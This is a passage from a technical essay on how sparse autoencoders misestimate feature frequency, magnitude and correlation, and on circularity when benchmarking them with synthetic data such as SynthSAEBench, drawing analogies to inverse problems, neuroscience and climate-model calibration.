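An SAE with an L1 penalty makes magnitudes too small. Take a single feature with true magnitude m and a latent that points in exactly the right direction. If the latent fires with strength a, the loss is

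(m − a)² + λa,

which is lowest at a = m − λ/2, or at a = 0 if m is below λ/2. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every firing, an effect called shrinkage. With λ = 0.4, a firing of strength 1 becomes 0.8, one of 0.3 becomes 0.1, and one of 0.15 disappears. Weak firings lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones.

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this kind of shrinkage because they don't use an L1 penalty, but their limits and thresholds still cut off weak firings. The remaining firings are stronger than average, so the measured magnitude is too high.

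The two errors can be compared on a feature whose magnitude is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Conjecture's generator:

| | Share of firings caught | Mean measured magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| True feature | 100% | 0.50 |
| L1 penalty with λ/2 = 0.3 | 70% | 0.35 |
| Firing threshold at 0.3 | 70% | 0.65 |

Both SAEs make the feature look 30% rarer than it is, but one makes it look weaker and the other stronger. A researcher who doesn't take the SAE's design into account therefore can't tell whether the feature's strength is overestimated or underestimated.

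Features without a latent can end up in the SAE's constant vector b. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features that fire with magnitude 1. The latent learned the first feature correctly. The second, which fires on 20% of samples, appeared in the constant vector with a length of 0.2. This length is the feature's average contribution, and adding it to every reconstruction lowers the error. A researcher who copies the constant vector into a generator would therefore turn some features that fire only occasionally into a fixed shift of every sample.

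### Correlation

Absorption affects all three statistics, correlation the most. Suppose a parent feature fires on 10% of samples and a child feature fires on 4%, always together with its parent. Both have magnitude 1, and their directions are perpendicular, say (1, 0) and (0, 1). The activation is then (0, 0) on 90% of samples, (1, 0) on 6% and (1, 1) on 4%.

An SAE with two latents can reconstruct these samples perfectly in two ways. It can learn the true features and fire both latents on the 4% of samples that contain the child. Or it can give the child's latent the combined direction (1, 1)/√2 and keep the parent's latent inactive whenever the child is present, which is called absorption. The combined direction must have length one, so the child's latent must fire with strength √2 ≈ 1.41 to produce (1, 1).

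Absorption uses one fewer active latent on 4% of samples, which lowers the average number of active latents from 0.14 to 0.10. It also lowers the L1 penalty, because the average total activation falls from 0.14 to 0.06 + 0.04 × 1.41 ≈ 0.117. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so any pressure towards sparsity favours absorption.

To find the correlation between two features that are each either active or inactive, subtract the rate at which they would fire together by chance from the rate at which they do, then divide by the product of their standard deviations. For the true features this gives

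(0.04 − 0.10 × 0.04) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.036 / 0.0588 ≈ +0.61.

The two latents never fire together, and the parent's latent fires on only 6% of samples:

(0 − 0.06 × 0.04) / √(0.06 × 0.94 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ −0.0024 / 0.0465 ≈ −0.05.

| | True features | Latents after absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of parent | 10% | 6% |
| Frequency of child | 4% | 4% |
| Magnitude of parent | 1 | 1 |
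| Magnitude of child | 1 | 1.41 |
| Samples with both active | 4% | 0% |
| Correlation | +0.61 | −0.05 |
| Cosine between directions | 0 | 0.71 |

A researcher would conclude from these statistics that the two features exclude each other, when one actually implies the other. Their directions now overlap strongly, which still reflects the connection. But overlap between directions represents superposition in a generator, so the researcher would record too little correlation and too much superposition.

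The example assumes complete absorption. If the parent's latent were inactive on only half of the child's firings, the correlation would be about +0.32, and it would become negative only once the latent missed about 94% of them.

Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a toy model with four features and four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE found all four. When the second feature fired only if the first did, the second feature's latent absorbed the first feature's direction, and the first feature's latent stopped firing when both features were present.

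The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. The latent for words starting with S doesn't fire on "short", but a latent specific to that word does. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much "starts with S" as the main latent does when that latent fires. Removing the "short" latent's contribution had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect was no longer significant when they first took the "starts with S" part out of the latent's direction.

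Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rates are probably too low, because they only include cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes over. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token.

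Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption but causes hedging. When a narrow SAE has a latent for only one of two correlated features, it can lower its error by mixing some of the other feature into that latent. In one toy model, Chanin and colleagues used a single latent to represent two features, a parent and a child that fires on 20% of the samples where the parent fires. The child's component in the latent was about a quarter as large as the parent's.

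This matches a direct calculation. If the encoder and decoder share one direction and there are no constant terms, the error is lowest when that direction has a child component 0.24 times as large as its parent component. Including the child component reduces the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.15 on samples where the parent fires. The latent still fires at the correct frequency, but its strength is about 0.97 when the parent is alone and 1.21 when the child is present, although the parent's true magnitude is always 1. Only one of the two features has a latent, so their correlation appears as a false spread in magnitude instead of being recorded as a correlation.

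The frequency can also be wrong with other kinds of correlation. If the two features can each occur alone but often fire together, the mixed latent also fires on some samples that contain only the missing feature. A strong enough L1 penalty prevents this, because it penalises the extra firings. If the features are negatively correlated, the latent takes on a negative component of the missing feature. A stronger penalty doesn't help, because the negative component causes no extra firings.

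To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and compared it with a copy trained for the same time without the new latents. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. These changes were largest in narrow SAEs, but some hedging remained even in the widest, with 65,536 latents. A researcher can't avoid both hedging and absorption by changing the width. Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to reduce absorption, hedge more because their inner groups of latents act as very narrow SAEs.

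TopK SAEs also have a problem because the number of active latents is fixed. For example, if 1,000 features each fire on 2% of samples, an average of 20 are active per sample. If half the samples are rich text with 30 active features and half are plain text with 10, any two features have a slight positive correlation of about 0.005, because both are more likely to fire in rich text. An SAE with k = 20 would miss ten features on every rich sample and fill ten places on every plain sample with latents whose features are inactive.

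If the autoencoder fills all 20 slots and spreads both kinds of error evenly over the latents, its recall and precision are both 0.75. By the formula, every measured frequency is then exactly right, at 2%, even though a quarter of the firings are wrong. But because exactly 20 of the 1,000 latents fire on every sample, one latent can only fire if another doesn't. This makes the average correlation between latents −1/999, or about −0.001. The effect on any one pair is small, but the difference in the number of active latents between rich and plain text disappears. BatchTopK avoids some of this by letting that number vary between samples.

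The strongest correlations between features may be missing from an SAE's statistics. *From Approximation to Emergence: A Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes in its chapter on SAEs that if two features always occur together, no method that only learns to reconstruct activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Two perpendicular features of magnitude 1 would then look like one feature of magnitude 1.41.

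Absorption, splitting, merging and the fixed number of latents all hide positive correlations between features or make them look negative. Mixed latents can also create spurious positive correlations, since two latents that both contain part of a third feature may fire together when it is active. Nobody has measured the net effect of these errors in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to learn about the correlations between features from the overlaps between decoder directions, which might recover some of the information missing from the firing statistics.

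### Can a researcher trust the latents that look meaningful?

A researcher could try to avoid these errors by keeping only latents with a clear meaning. They could test this approach by training the same SAE again from a different random starting point. If SAEs find the features that the model uses, the second SAE should find the same ones as the first.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with SAEs of about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160m, using the same data in the same order. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, as the MCC matches latents and features, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared, and 30% were shared in SAEs of 131,000 latents on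 Llama 3 8B.

The fraction of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one still had no counterpart in any of the others. Wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and longer training increased that fraction. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more of their latents than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies had found that small L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared over 90% of theirs.

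Many of the unshared latents had a clear meaning. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model used that description to predict its firings with a score of 0.865. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a vague description and a score of 0.56. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that its latents are not a complete list of the features the model uses.

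*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the replies. Lan and colleagues found that the latents of different SAEs span similar spaces, even when the SAEs come from different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These latents fall into small groups, and each group spans nearly the same space in every run. On this view, different SAEs learn nearly the same space but use different axes within it.

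Ghosh and colleagues add that some disagreement comes from too little training data. They compared SAEs trained on part of the data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference with much less data. They also prove that the latents of two such SAEs converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same latents, an assumption that the replies about shared spaces call into question.

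These replies are more reassuring about reconstruction than about statistics. Frequency, magnitude and correlation are measured on individual latents, so two SAEs that use different axes for the same space can give different values for all three. The unstable latents contribute little, so the important ones could still have reliable statistics. But rare features also contribute little, and published generators differ most in the frequencies they give rare features. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the most frequent latents tended to be shared by all the SAEs and the rarest tended to be unshared, although many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones.

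Agreement between SAEs wouldn't prove that the statistics are right, either. Training pushes all SAEs of one design towards absorption, so their statistics may all be distorted in the same way. Two SAEs could also learn mostly different latents and still have nearly the same overall distribution of frequencies, because they have the same width and L0.

SAEs can also find latents that look meaningful in a network that has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found features even in transformers with random weights. This may be because a random network still produces similar activations for similar inputs, so patterns in the text can reach the SAE without any learning. If so, some regularities in latent statistics, such as a long tail of frequencies, might come from the text. The result doesn't rule out that SAEs find more in a trained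 network.

Korznikov and colleagues' own experiments use partly random SAEs but leave the language model intact. Of these SAEs, the soft-frozen decoder comes closest to an ordinary SAE on interpretability, with a reported score of 0.87 against 0.90. Each of its directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

Korznikov and colleagues tried this variant because an ordinary SAE had reached most of its final explained variance after 5% of training, while most of its directions had hardly moved. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, there is practically no chance that any of 73,728 random directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature. The soft-frozen SAE's latents are therefore very unlikely to start near a particular true feature, and they can't move far. Yet a language model can describe these latents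 well enough to predict when they fire.

But the random SAEs don't match ordinary ones on every measure. In 30 statistical comparisons with three training runs each, the ordinary SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at classification with a single latent in 21, and at targeted edits in 20. The interpretability scores come from a single run and 200 latents per SAE. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing.

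They also discuss the objection that single latents are the wrong thing to test, because SAEs may represent a concept with a group of latents. When they allowed five latents per concept, the ordinary SAEs still led the best random variant by only 3 to 8%. Even if the objection were right, it wouldn't help a researcher who wants to copy the statistics of individual latents.

The interpretability test is weak at detecting errors in frequency. Korznikov and colleagues give a language model 50 texts on which a latent fires and 50 random texts on which it doesn't, and ask it to tell them apart using the latent's description. If each text is one sample, the parent latent from the example above is silent on 94% of texts, and 4% of all texts contain the parent feature without making the latent fire. So about two of the 50 random texts would contain the missed feature. A language model that recognises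 the parent feature perfectly would classify all 50 firing texts and about 48 of the others correctly. The latent would score about 0.98 for interpretability, even though its measured frequency is 40% too low and its correlation with the child has the wrong sign.

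## When is it circular to test a sparse autoencoder on data shaped by sparse autoencoders?

A synthetic test can depend on SAEs in four ways. The generator may assume the same form of data as an SAE, include only the kinds of features SAEs find, or have parameters set from the statistics of SAE latents. A researcher may also judge the data realistic because SAEs behave similarly on the data and on a language model's activations. Each dependence can occur without the others, and each undermines a different conclusion.

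### What each dependence undermines

The generators described so far all build activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, and an SAE rebuilds activations in the same form. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues also assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths, and they prove that under certain conditions their training method recovers all the features in such data. The proof matters if language models store concepts this way, but neither the proof nor a good score on data of this form is evidence that they do. Chen and colleagues also trained SAEs on a real language model with 1.5 billion parameters. There they could measure reconstruction, sparsity and agreement between training runs, but not whether the features were the true ones.

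Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention that a concept could occupy a curved surface instead of a single direction, or that activations could lie in polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. SynthSAEBench contains neither structure, so it can't show how well SAEs would perform on data with either one.

A generator can also omit features that have the right form. Suppose a language model has 10,000 features and an SAE finds the 2,000 most frequent ones. A researcher builds a generator with those 2,000, and a second SAE recovers 1,800 of them. The second SAE scores 90%, but those 1,800 are only 18% of the model's features. Selecting features this way undermines claims about how complete an SAE's list is, though claims about the features it does find may still hold.

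If a researcher generates test data using statistics copied from an SAE, such as how often its latents fire, a good score on that data can't show that those statistics were right. The problem is worse when the SAE's training rule sets the statistics, as in the SAE that Ayonrinde proposed. Chen and colleagues' training method also does this, by adjusting how easily each latent fires to keep its frequency close to a target, for instance 10% for the first group of latents and half as much for each group after it.

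Finally, a researcher may build the generator without using any numbers from SAEs but still use SAEs to judge it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five ways in which SAEs behave on SynthSAEBench as they do on language models, and infer that results on the benchmark carry over. But a generator that lacks some property of language models will pass this check equally well if that property doesn't affect how SAEs behave. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the data resemble a language model's activations in other respects.

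### Testing an SAE against its own output

The test is most circular when a researcher copies every statistic from an SAE, latent by latent. Let θ be the true statistics of a language model's features: their directions, frequencies, magnitudes and correlations. Let M(θ) be the statistics measured from an SAE trained on data with statistics θ. M depends on the SAE's design, width and L0, and the notation omits random differences between training runs. This setup also assumes that the model's activations have the generator's form, since otherwise θ would not exist.

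The researcher wants to know whether M(θ) is close to θ, but can't check because θ is unknown. So they set the generator to M(θ), train a second SAE of the same kind on its data, and read off M(M(θ)). The score compares this with the generator's settings. A good score therefore shows that

M(M(θ)) ≈ M(θ),

while the researcher wanted to show that

M(θ) ≈ θ.

The first statement can be true even when the second is badly wrong. For example, rounding 3.4 gives 3, and rounding 3 gives 3 again, but this doesn't show that the original number was 3.

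The absorbed parent and child features from the previous section behave the same way. The first SAE has one latent for "parent without child", which fires on 6% of samples, and one for "parent with child", which fires on 4%. A generator with these settings has two mutually exclusive features and no hierarchy. The features' directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, and their magnitudes are 1 and 1.41. The generator produces the vector (1, 0) on 6% of samples, (1, 1) on 4% and (0, 0) on the rest.

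These are exactly the activation vectors that the true features produced. Only the answer key has changed. The second SAE should therefore learn the same two latents as the first, and they now get full marks:

| | Scored against the true features | Scored against the first SAE's latents |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for the parent | 0.60 | 1 |
| F1 for the parent | 0.75 | 1 |
| Cosine for the child | 0.71 | 1 |
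| MCC | 0.85 | 1 |

The sparsity pressure that caused the original mistake now pushes the second SAE towards the right answer, because there is nothing left for it to absorb.

This argument rests on a two-feature example rather than an experiment. With thousands of features, training could go wrong in ways the example doesn't include. The new data would also differ from the language model's activations, because no SAE reconstructs those perfectly. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, ordinary SAEs captured about 85% of the variance in one layer. A generator made from their latents would leave out the other 15% and any features in it, which would probably make the second SAE's task easier.

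The argument doesn't apply to every error. It depends on M making the mistake once and then leaving the result alone, and some mistakes happen again on the second pass. Take the feature from the previous section whose magnitude is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An SAE with a firing threshold of 0.3 misses 30% of its firings. If the researcher copies the remaining magnitudes, which lie between 0.3 and 1, a second SAE with the same threshold misses nothing. An L1 penalty that subtracts 0.3 from every firing also loses 30% of them, but the copied magnitudes now lie between 0 and 0.7, and the second SAE subtracts 0.3 again:

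| | Firings caught by the first SAE | Firings caught by the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Firing threshold at 0.3 | 70% | 100% |
| L1 penalty that subtracts 0.3 | 70% | 57% |

So the test would reveal shrinkage but not the effect of the threshold. It would partly reveal the threshold's effect if the researcher copied only the mean and standard deviation of the magnitudes and drew new magnitudes from a normal distribution, as the SynthSAEBench software does. About 4% of the new firings would then fall below 0.3, and the second SAE would miss them.

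A researcher can use a circular test to show that an SAE is wrong, but not that it is right. If the first SAE had been exactly right, the generator's settings would equal the true ones, and a second SAE of the same kind would also be right. A clear failure by the second SAE therefore means that the first was wrong somewhere, provided that the language model's activations have the generator's form and both SAEs were trained the same way.

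### Does a failure count if the test is meant to be easy?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend SynthSAEBench on similar grounds, describing it as a lower-bound test. Its activations are sums of feature directions, as SAEs assume, so they argue that an SAE that fails there has "little hope" on a language model, where that assumption may be false. On this view, using data that suit SAEs does no harm as long as researchers draw conclusions only from failures.

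Even the best SAE design, Matryoshka, reaches an F1 of only about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is how researchers design and train SAEs, not the linear representation hypothesis. The result shows that SAEs make mistakes even when the hypothesis is true, but not that the hypothesis is true of language models or that departures from it cause no further mistakes.

An SAE's failure on synthetic data counts against it only if the features can be detected from that data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked this by training linear probes on 2 million activations, with the true feature firings as labels. For the 4,096 most frequent features, the probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contain the information needed to detect these features, though the probes learned from labels, which an SAE doesn't have.

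The data must also be no harder than reality. Their linear form makes them easier in one respect, but a researcher can make them harder in others, for example by crowding the features more closely than a language model does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure crowding by taking each feature's largest overlap with any other feature and averaging over all features. For N random directions in D dimensions, they give the exact distribution of the largest overlap:

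P(largest overlap ≤ x) = [F(x²)]^(N−1)

Here F is the cumulative distribution function of a Beta(1/2, (D−1)/2) variable, so F(x²) is the probability that two random directions overlap by at most x. A direction's largest overlap is below x only if its overlaps with all N−1 other directions are. The mean largest overlap is about 0.15 for SynthSAEBench. In 6,000 dimensions, it would be below 0.1 even with 10 trillion features. By this measure, the benchmark is harder than a large modern language model, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, but roughly as hard as their billion-feature estimate for Gemma 2 2B.

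Korznikov and colleagues' data are far more crowded. The exact formula gives a mean largest overlap of about 0.36 for 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also give a shortcut, √(ln N / D), but its values are too low: 0.28 here and 0.11 for their own benchmark.) Reaching 0.36 in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would take roughly 10^70 random features.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting "would only increase the difficulty", because their features fire independently and those of a real network don't. Correlations may increase the difficulty, but a realistic setting would also have many more dimensions, which reduces the crowding among features.

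The largest overlap isn't the only measure of difficulty, because it ignores how many features are active. Suppose all active features have the same magnitude and random directions. A measurement along an inactive feature's direction then picks up a little of each active one, and the total is typically √(L0/D) times that magnitude. If this background is large and there are many features, some inactive ones will measure as strong as an active one by chance. The following table compares the two datasets with Gemma 2 2B, on the assumption that it has a billion features with 200 active per token:

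| | Mean largest overlap | Background | Inactive features that look active, per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.45 | 40 |
| Gemma 2 2B, under these assumptions | 0.13 | 0.29 | 340,000 |

Gemma is the easiest of the three by overlap, in the middle by background, and by far the hardest by number of false matches. Both assumed values for Gemma are uncertain, and a different guess would change the last two columns a great deal. Its background would be as strong as in Korznikov and colleagues' data only if about 460 features were active per token. Nobody knows enough about the true features to say whether either dataset is easier than a language model, so the lower-bound condition is unproven for both.

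The failures still provide some evidence about the SAEs. TopK recovered 99.9% of Korznikov and colleagues' features when all of them fired equally often, so crowding doesn't make that dataset unsolvable, yet the other three designs failed on it. Korznikov and colleagues also trained all four designs on SynthSAEBench, which is less crowded, and TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, its average best-match cosine was 0.64, against 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka.

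Matryoshka therefore came last on the benchmark where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked it first. The two groups used different scores, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK. They had also added a term to Matryoshka's loss that brings inactive latents back into use, while Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own synthetic experiments. A failure may thus come from how a design was trained, and other researchers could avoid it without changing the design.

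Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's success an artifact of their simplified data, because on a real language model its randomised versions came close to the fully trained one. This fits a lower-bound test, in which a pass proves little. But if simplified data can favour one design, they can also disadvantage another, so a failure may be an artifact too.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately make the test harder by recommending SAEs with a quarter as many latents as there are features. An SAE that narrow is prone to hedging, so minimizing the training loss can lead it away from a perfect score. They say they want designs that recover features cleanly even when the SAE is too narrow. That aim is reasonable, but the one-to-four ratio is a guess, and if it is harsher than the real ratio, it would break the lower-bound condition.

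Calibrating a generator to SAE output would often help meet that condition. It removes hierarchies, leaves out features that SAEs can't find, and drops whatever the first SAE failed to reconstruct. But it can also make the data harder. The latents for the absorbed parent and child have a cosine similarity of 0.71 and never fire together. If a researcher copied their directions and frequencies but let them fire independently, the synthetic data would sometimes have two strongly overlapping features active at once, which never happened in the original data.

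### Using one model to make the data and to interpret them

A similar problem arises when researchers infer hidden causes from measurements, such as an object's shape from the sound waves it scatters. Colton and Kress introduced the term "inverse crime" for using the same mathematical model both to simulate the measurements and to infer the causes from them. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) warns that this can make a method's error look smaller than it is.

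SAE tests come close to an inverse crime, because the generator and the decoder use the same formula. A possible defence is that the SAE has to learn the feature directions. *Data driven regularization by projection* uses a similar defence for a method that learns from pairs of causes and measurements without being given the model that produced them. The defence only partly covers SAEs, because the researcher builds the assumption of a sparse sum into their design.

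Electrical impedance tomography reconstructs the conductivity inside a body from electrical measurements on its surface. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of the field, describes testing on noise-free data simulated with the same model used for reconstruction as a natural first step, because a failure points to a fault in the program. The next step is to simulate the data with an independent model, such as one that divides the body into a much finer mesh. The first step closely resembles a lower-bound test, except that removing the noise and using an identical model can only make the task easier, while the crowding and hierarchy in an SAE benchmark could make it harder than the real task.

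Testing on data from an independent model helps only if that model changes something the method depends on. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains a method on data from one numerical solver for wave scattering and tests it on data from two less accurate solvers. The simulated measurements changed by up to 10%, but the adjoints, which are computed from the measurements using the physical model, stayed essentially the same. This is a mild test if the method relies mainly on the adjoints. Replacing SynthSAEBench's power law with another long-tailed curve might be an equally mild test for an SAE that learns only the most frequent features.

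Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, objects to the rule that researchers should never use the same model both to generate test data and to recover the hidden values from it. He shows that such a test can reveal that a problem has several solutions. For example, suppose the measurement equals p − p², where p is the hidden value. Then p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 both give 0.24, so even a researcher with the correct model can't tell them apart. A researcher who assumes that the measurement equals p misses this ambiguity and gets only one answer, 0.24, which is 40% too low if the true value is 0.4.

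The parent and child features have the same ambiguity, since the true account and the absorbed one produce identical activations. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues could still show absorption in a toy model whose data had the form that SAEs assume, because they had set the hierarchy themselves and knew which account was true. Data of this form can therefore reveal absorption, unless the features treated as correct are copied from an SAE. In one of Wirgin's examples, reflected waves of a single frequency are compatible with many positions of a mirror, and measuring at a second frequency rules out the false ones. By analogy, deciding between the true and absorbed accounts takes another kind of evidence, because more activations of the same kind fit both equally well.

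An inverse crime may distort comparisons between methods less than it distorts absolute scores. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) considers this problem in its own experiments, which use the same process to blur and shrink the training and test images. It argues that a different process might lower all the scores but should leave the order of the loss functions unchanged, and the order did hold when the researchers varied the amount of blur. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied SynthSAEBench, the broad order of the SAE designs also stayed the same, which supports a similar claim. But the argument requires the shared assumption to help all methods about equally. That is doubtful for TopK, which fixes the number of active latents per sample and may gain more than other designs when the number of active features varies little.

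### Choosing what to test by looking at the results

Neuroscientists call it circular analysis, or "double dipping", when a researcher uses the same data to choose what to test and to test it. They often credit the warning to Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009). *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which a researcher records a group of neurons before and after a manipulation and finds no overall change. The researcher then splits the neurons by their activity before the manipulation and finds that activity rose in the neurons that started low. Chance alone can produce this result, because a neuron whose activity happened to be unusually low in the first recording will usually be closer to its average in the second.

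Selecting what to study in advance can also hide results. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory recall, looked for connections across the whole brain instead of only in regions that had become more active. The regions with the largest increases in activity were almost absent from the three networks it found. According to the paper, the results would have been strikingly different if the analysis had covered only those regions. A generator that contains only features SAEs have found carries the same risk, because a researcher has no way to notice which features are missing.

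Using the data to choose what to analyze isn't always circular. In *Alpha/beta power decreases track the fidelity of stimulus-specific information*, researchers chose a brain region because blood-flow signals there carried information about what a person was seeing or hearing. They then tested whether this information was related to the strength of certain brain waves in the same region. They argue that the choice would bias the result only if the brain waves also carried that information, and they report moderate evidence that the waves don't.

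By the same reasoning, some borrowing from SAEs can be acceptable. Korznikov and colleagues took their ratio of features to dimensions from the sizes of existing SAEs, which doesn't bring any latent's absorption errors into their data. But the neuroscientists tested whether their two quantities were linked, and a researcher who borrows a number from an SAE would likewise have to show that it isn't linked to the error under test. For example, a frequency law taken from an SAE would be hard to defend in a test of whether SAEs find rare features, because SAEs that miss rare features also distort the law.

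Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that circular reasoning affected more than 3,000 studies in that field over a decade. The researchers inadvertently presented existing knowledge as a new discovery. He recommends that researchers first build existing knowledge into a benchmark model, and count a finding as new only if the benchmark can't account for it.

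### Tuning and testing with the same evidence

Climate scientists tune their models to past observations but disagree about whether those observations can then support the models. In *Evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*, Werndl quotes a report in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) says that agreement with an observation can't build confidence in a model tuned to match it. Many philosophers, including Worrall, hold similar views.

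Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate models, calibration, and confirmation*, disagree. They argue that using evidence twice is proper on a Bayesian account, in which evidence supports one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first. Suppose two climate models each have ten possible settings, all equally plausible in advance. Five of the first model's settings reproduce the observed warming, but only one of the second's does. The observation favours the first model by five to one and also shows which settings to keep. Both conclusions follow from the same calculation, so neither is a mistake.

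By this standard, a generator can gain support from an observation its builders tuned it to match, but only if rival generators would have matched it less easily. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned the length of their activation vectors to Pythia-160m. The resulting match can't count in the generator's favour under the IPCC's rule, but it could under Steele and Werndl's. Even then, it gives almost no support here, because the length constrains the generator's settings so weakly.

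Steele and Werndl also distinguish between showing that one model is better than another and showing that a model is adequate in its own right. Showing adequacy requires knowing how probable the evidence is under every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. Steele and Werndl accept that claims of adequacy are often unwarranted, but they don't blame the double use of evidence. SynthSAEBench has the same problem with properties of real networks that nobody has thought to model, and calibrating every number without an SAE wouldn't solve it.

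Their defence doesn't extend to scoring an SAE against its own output. Climate scientists test a model against observations from thermometers and satellites, whereas here the SAE is both the measuring instrument and the thing being tested. Setting a generator to an SAE's statistics and then scoring a similar SAE on it is like marking the degrees on one thermometer by copying another of the same make, then taking their agreement as proof that both are accurate. The scoring involves no new observation of the language model, so it provides no evidence that either SAE is accurate.

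Steele and Werndl later made the rule against double use more precise. *Model-selection theory* (Steele and Werndl 2018) calls the usual intuitions about it "too crude", while *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (Steele and Werndl 2016) finds that cross-validation preserves part of what is right about them. In cross-validation, a researcher tunes a model on some of the data and tests it on the rest, which guards against fitting chance features of one dataset. It wouldn't remove the circularity for SAEs, because absorption doesn't come from chance features of particular texts, and a second SAE trained on the other half of the data would probably have the same gaps.

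## What does it show when synthetic data reproduce behaviour seen on language models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso guessed most of SynthSAEBench's settings, so they defend its realism by its results rather than its settings. Five patterns that researchers had seen in SAEs trained on language models also appear on the synthetic data, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on the benchmark "transfers to results on real LLM SAEs". This match is good evidence only if unrealistic data would not have produced the patterns, and most of the five would probably appear on a wide range of data.

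### The five patterns

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on the benchmark: L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. Each SAE had 4,096 latents and trained on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and trained five SAEs of each design at each L0 value.

Matching Pursuit SAEs have no separate encoder and pick their latents one at a time. At each step, the SAE finds the latent whose direction best fits what remains of the input and subtracts that latent's contribution, stopping after k picks. In the worked sample in the first section, "plural noun" with strength 3 and "legal text" with strength 5 produced the vector (6, 4, 0). Given this vector, an SAE that holds the true directions first picks "legal text", with a strength of 6.8. This leaves (1.92, −1.44, 0), so it then picks "plural noun", with a strength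 of 1.92. Both picks are right, but "legal text" is too strong and "plural noun" too weak, because the first step also removes part of the contribution of "plural noun".

Several of the patterns involve SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs on language models, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues introduced in *SAEBench* (2025).

| Pattern on language models | Result on SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|
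| Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench but reconstruct poorly | Highest F1 (about 0.88) and highest MCC, poor explained variance |
| Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on SAEBench | Highest explained variance, poor F1 and MCC |
| Supervised probes detect concepts better than SAE latents do | Mean F1 of 0.974 for the probes, 0.88 for the best SAE |
| A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision | The same, between L0 15 and 45 |
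| BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well | Nearly equal F1 at L0 20 and 25, and close on MCC and explained variance |

The two columns measure quality differently. F1 and MCC use the true features, while SAEBench uses proxies, so the first two rows match only if the proxies reflect the quality of the latents.

The synthetic data also reproduce the order of SAE designs seen on language models, but not the size of their scores. In a later experiment on SynthSAEBench, Chanin found that classifiers using 16 latents could detect a single feature with an accuracy above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE. SAEBench's version of this test, using five latents of a widely used SAE on Gemma 2 2B, gives an accuracy of about 0.85. The gap has several possible causes, since the number of latents differs and a human label such as "doctor" may not correspond to one feature. Comparing only which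 design comes first would miss this gap.

### Would other data show the same patterns?

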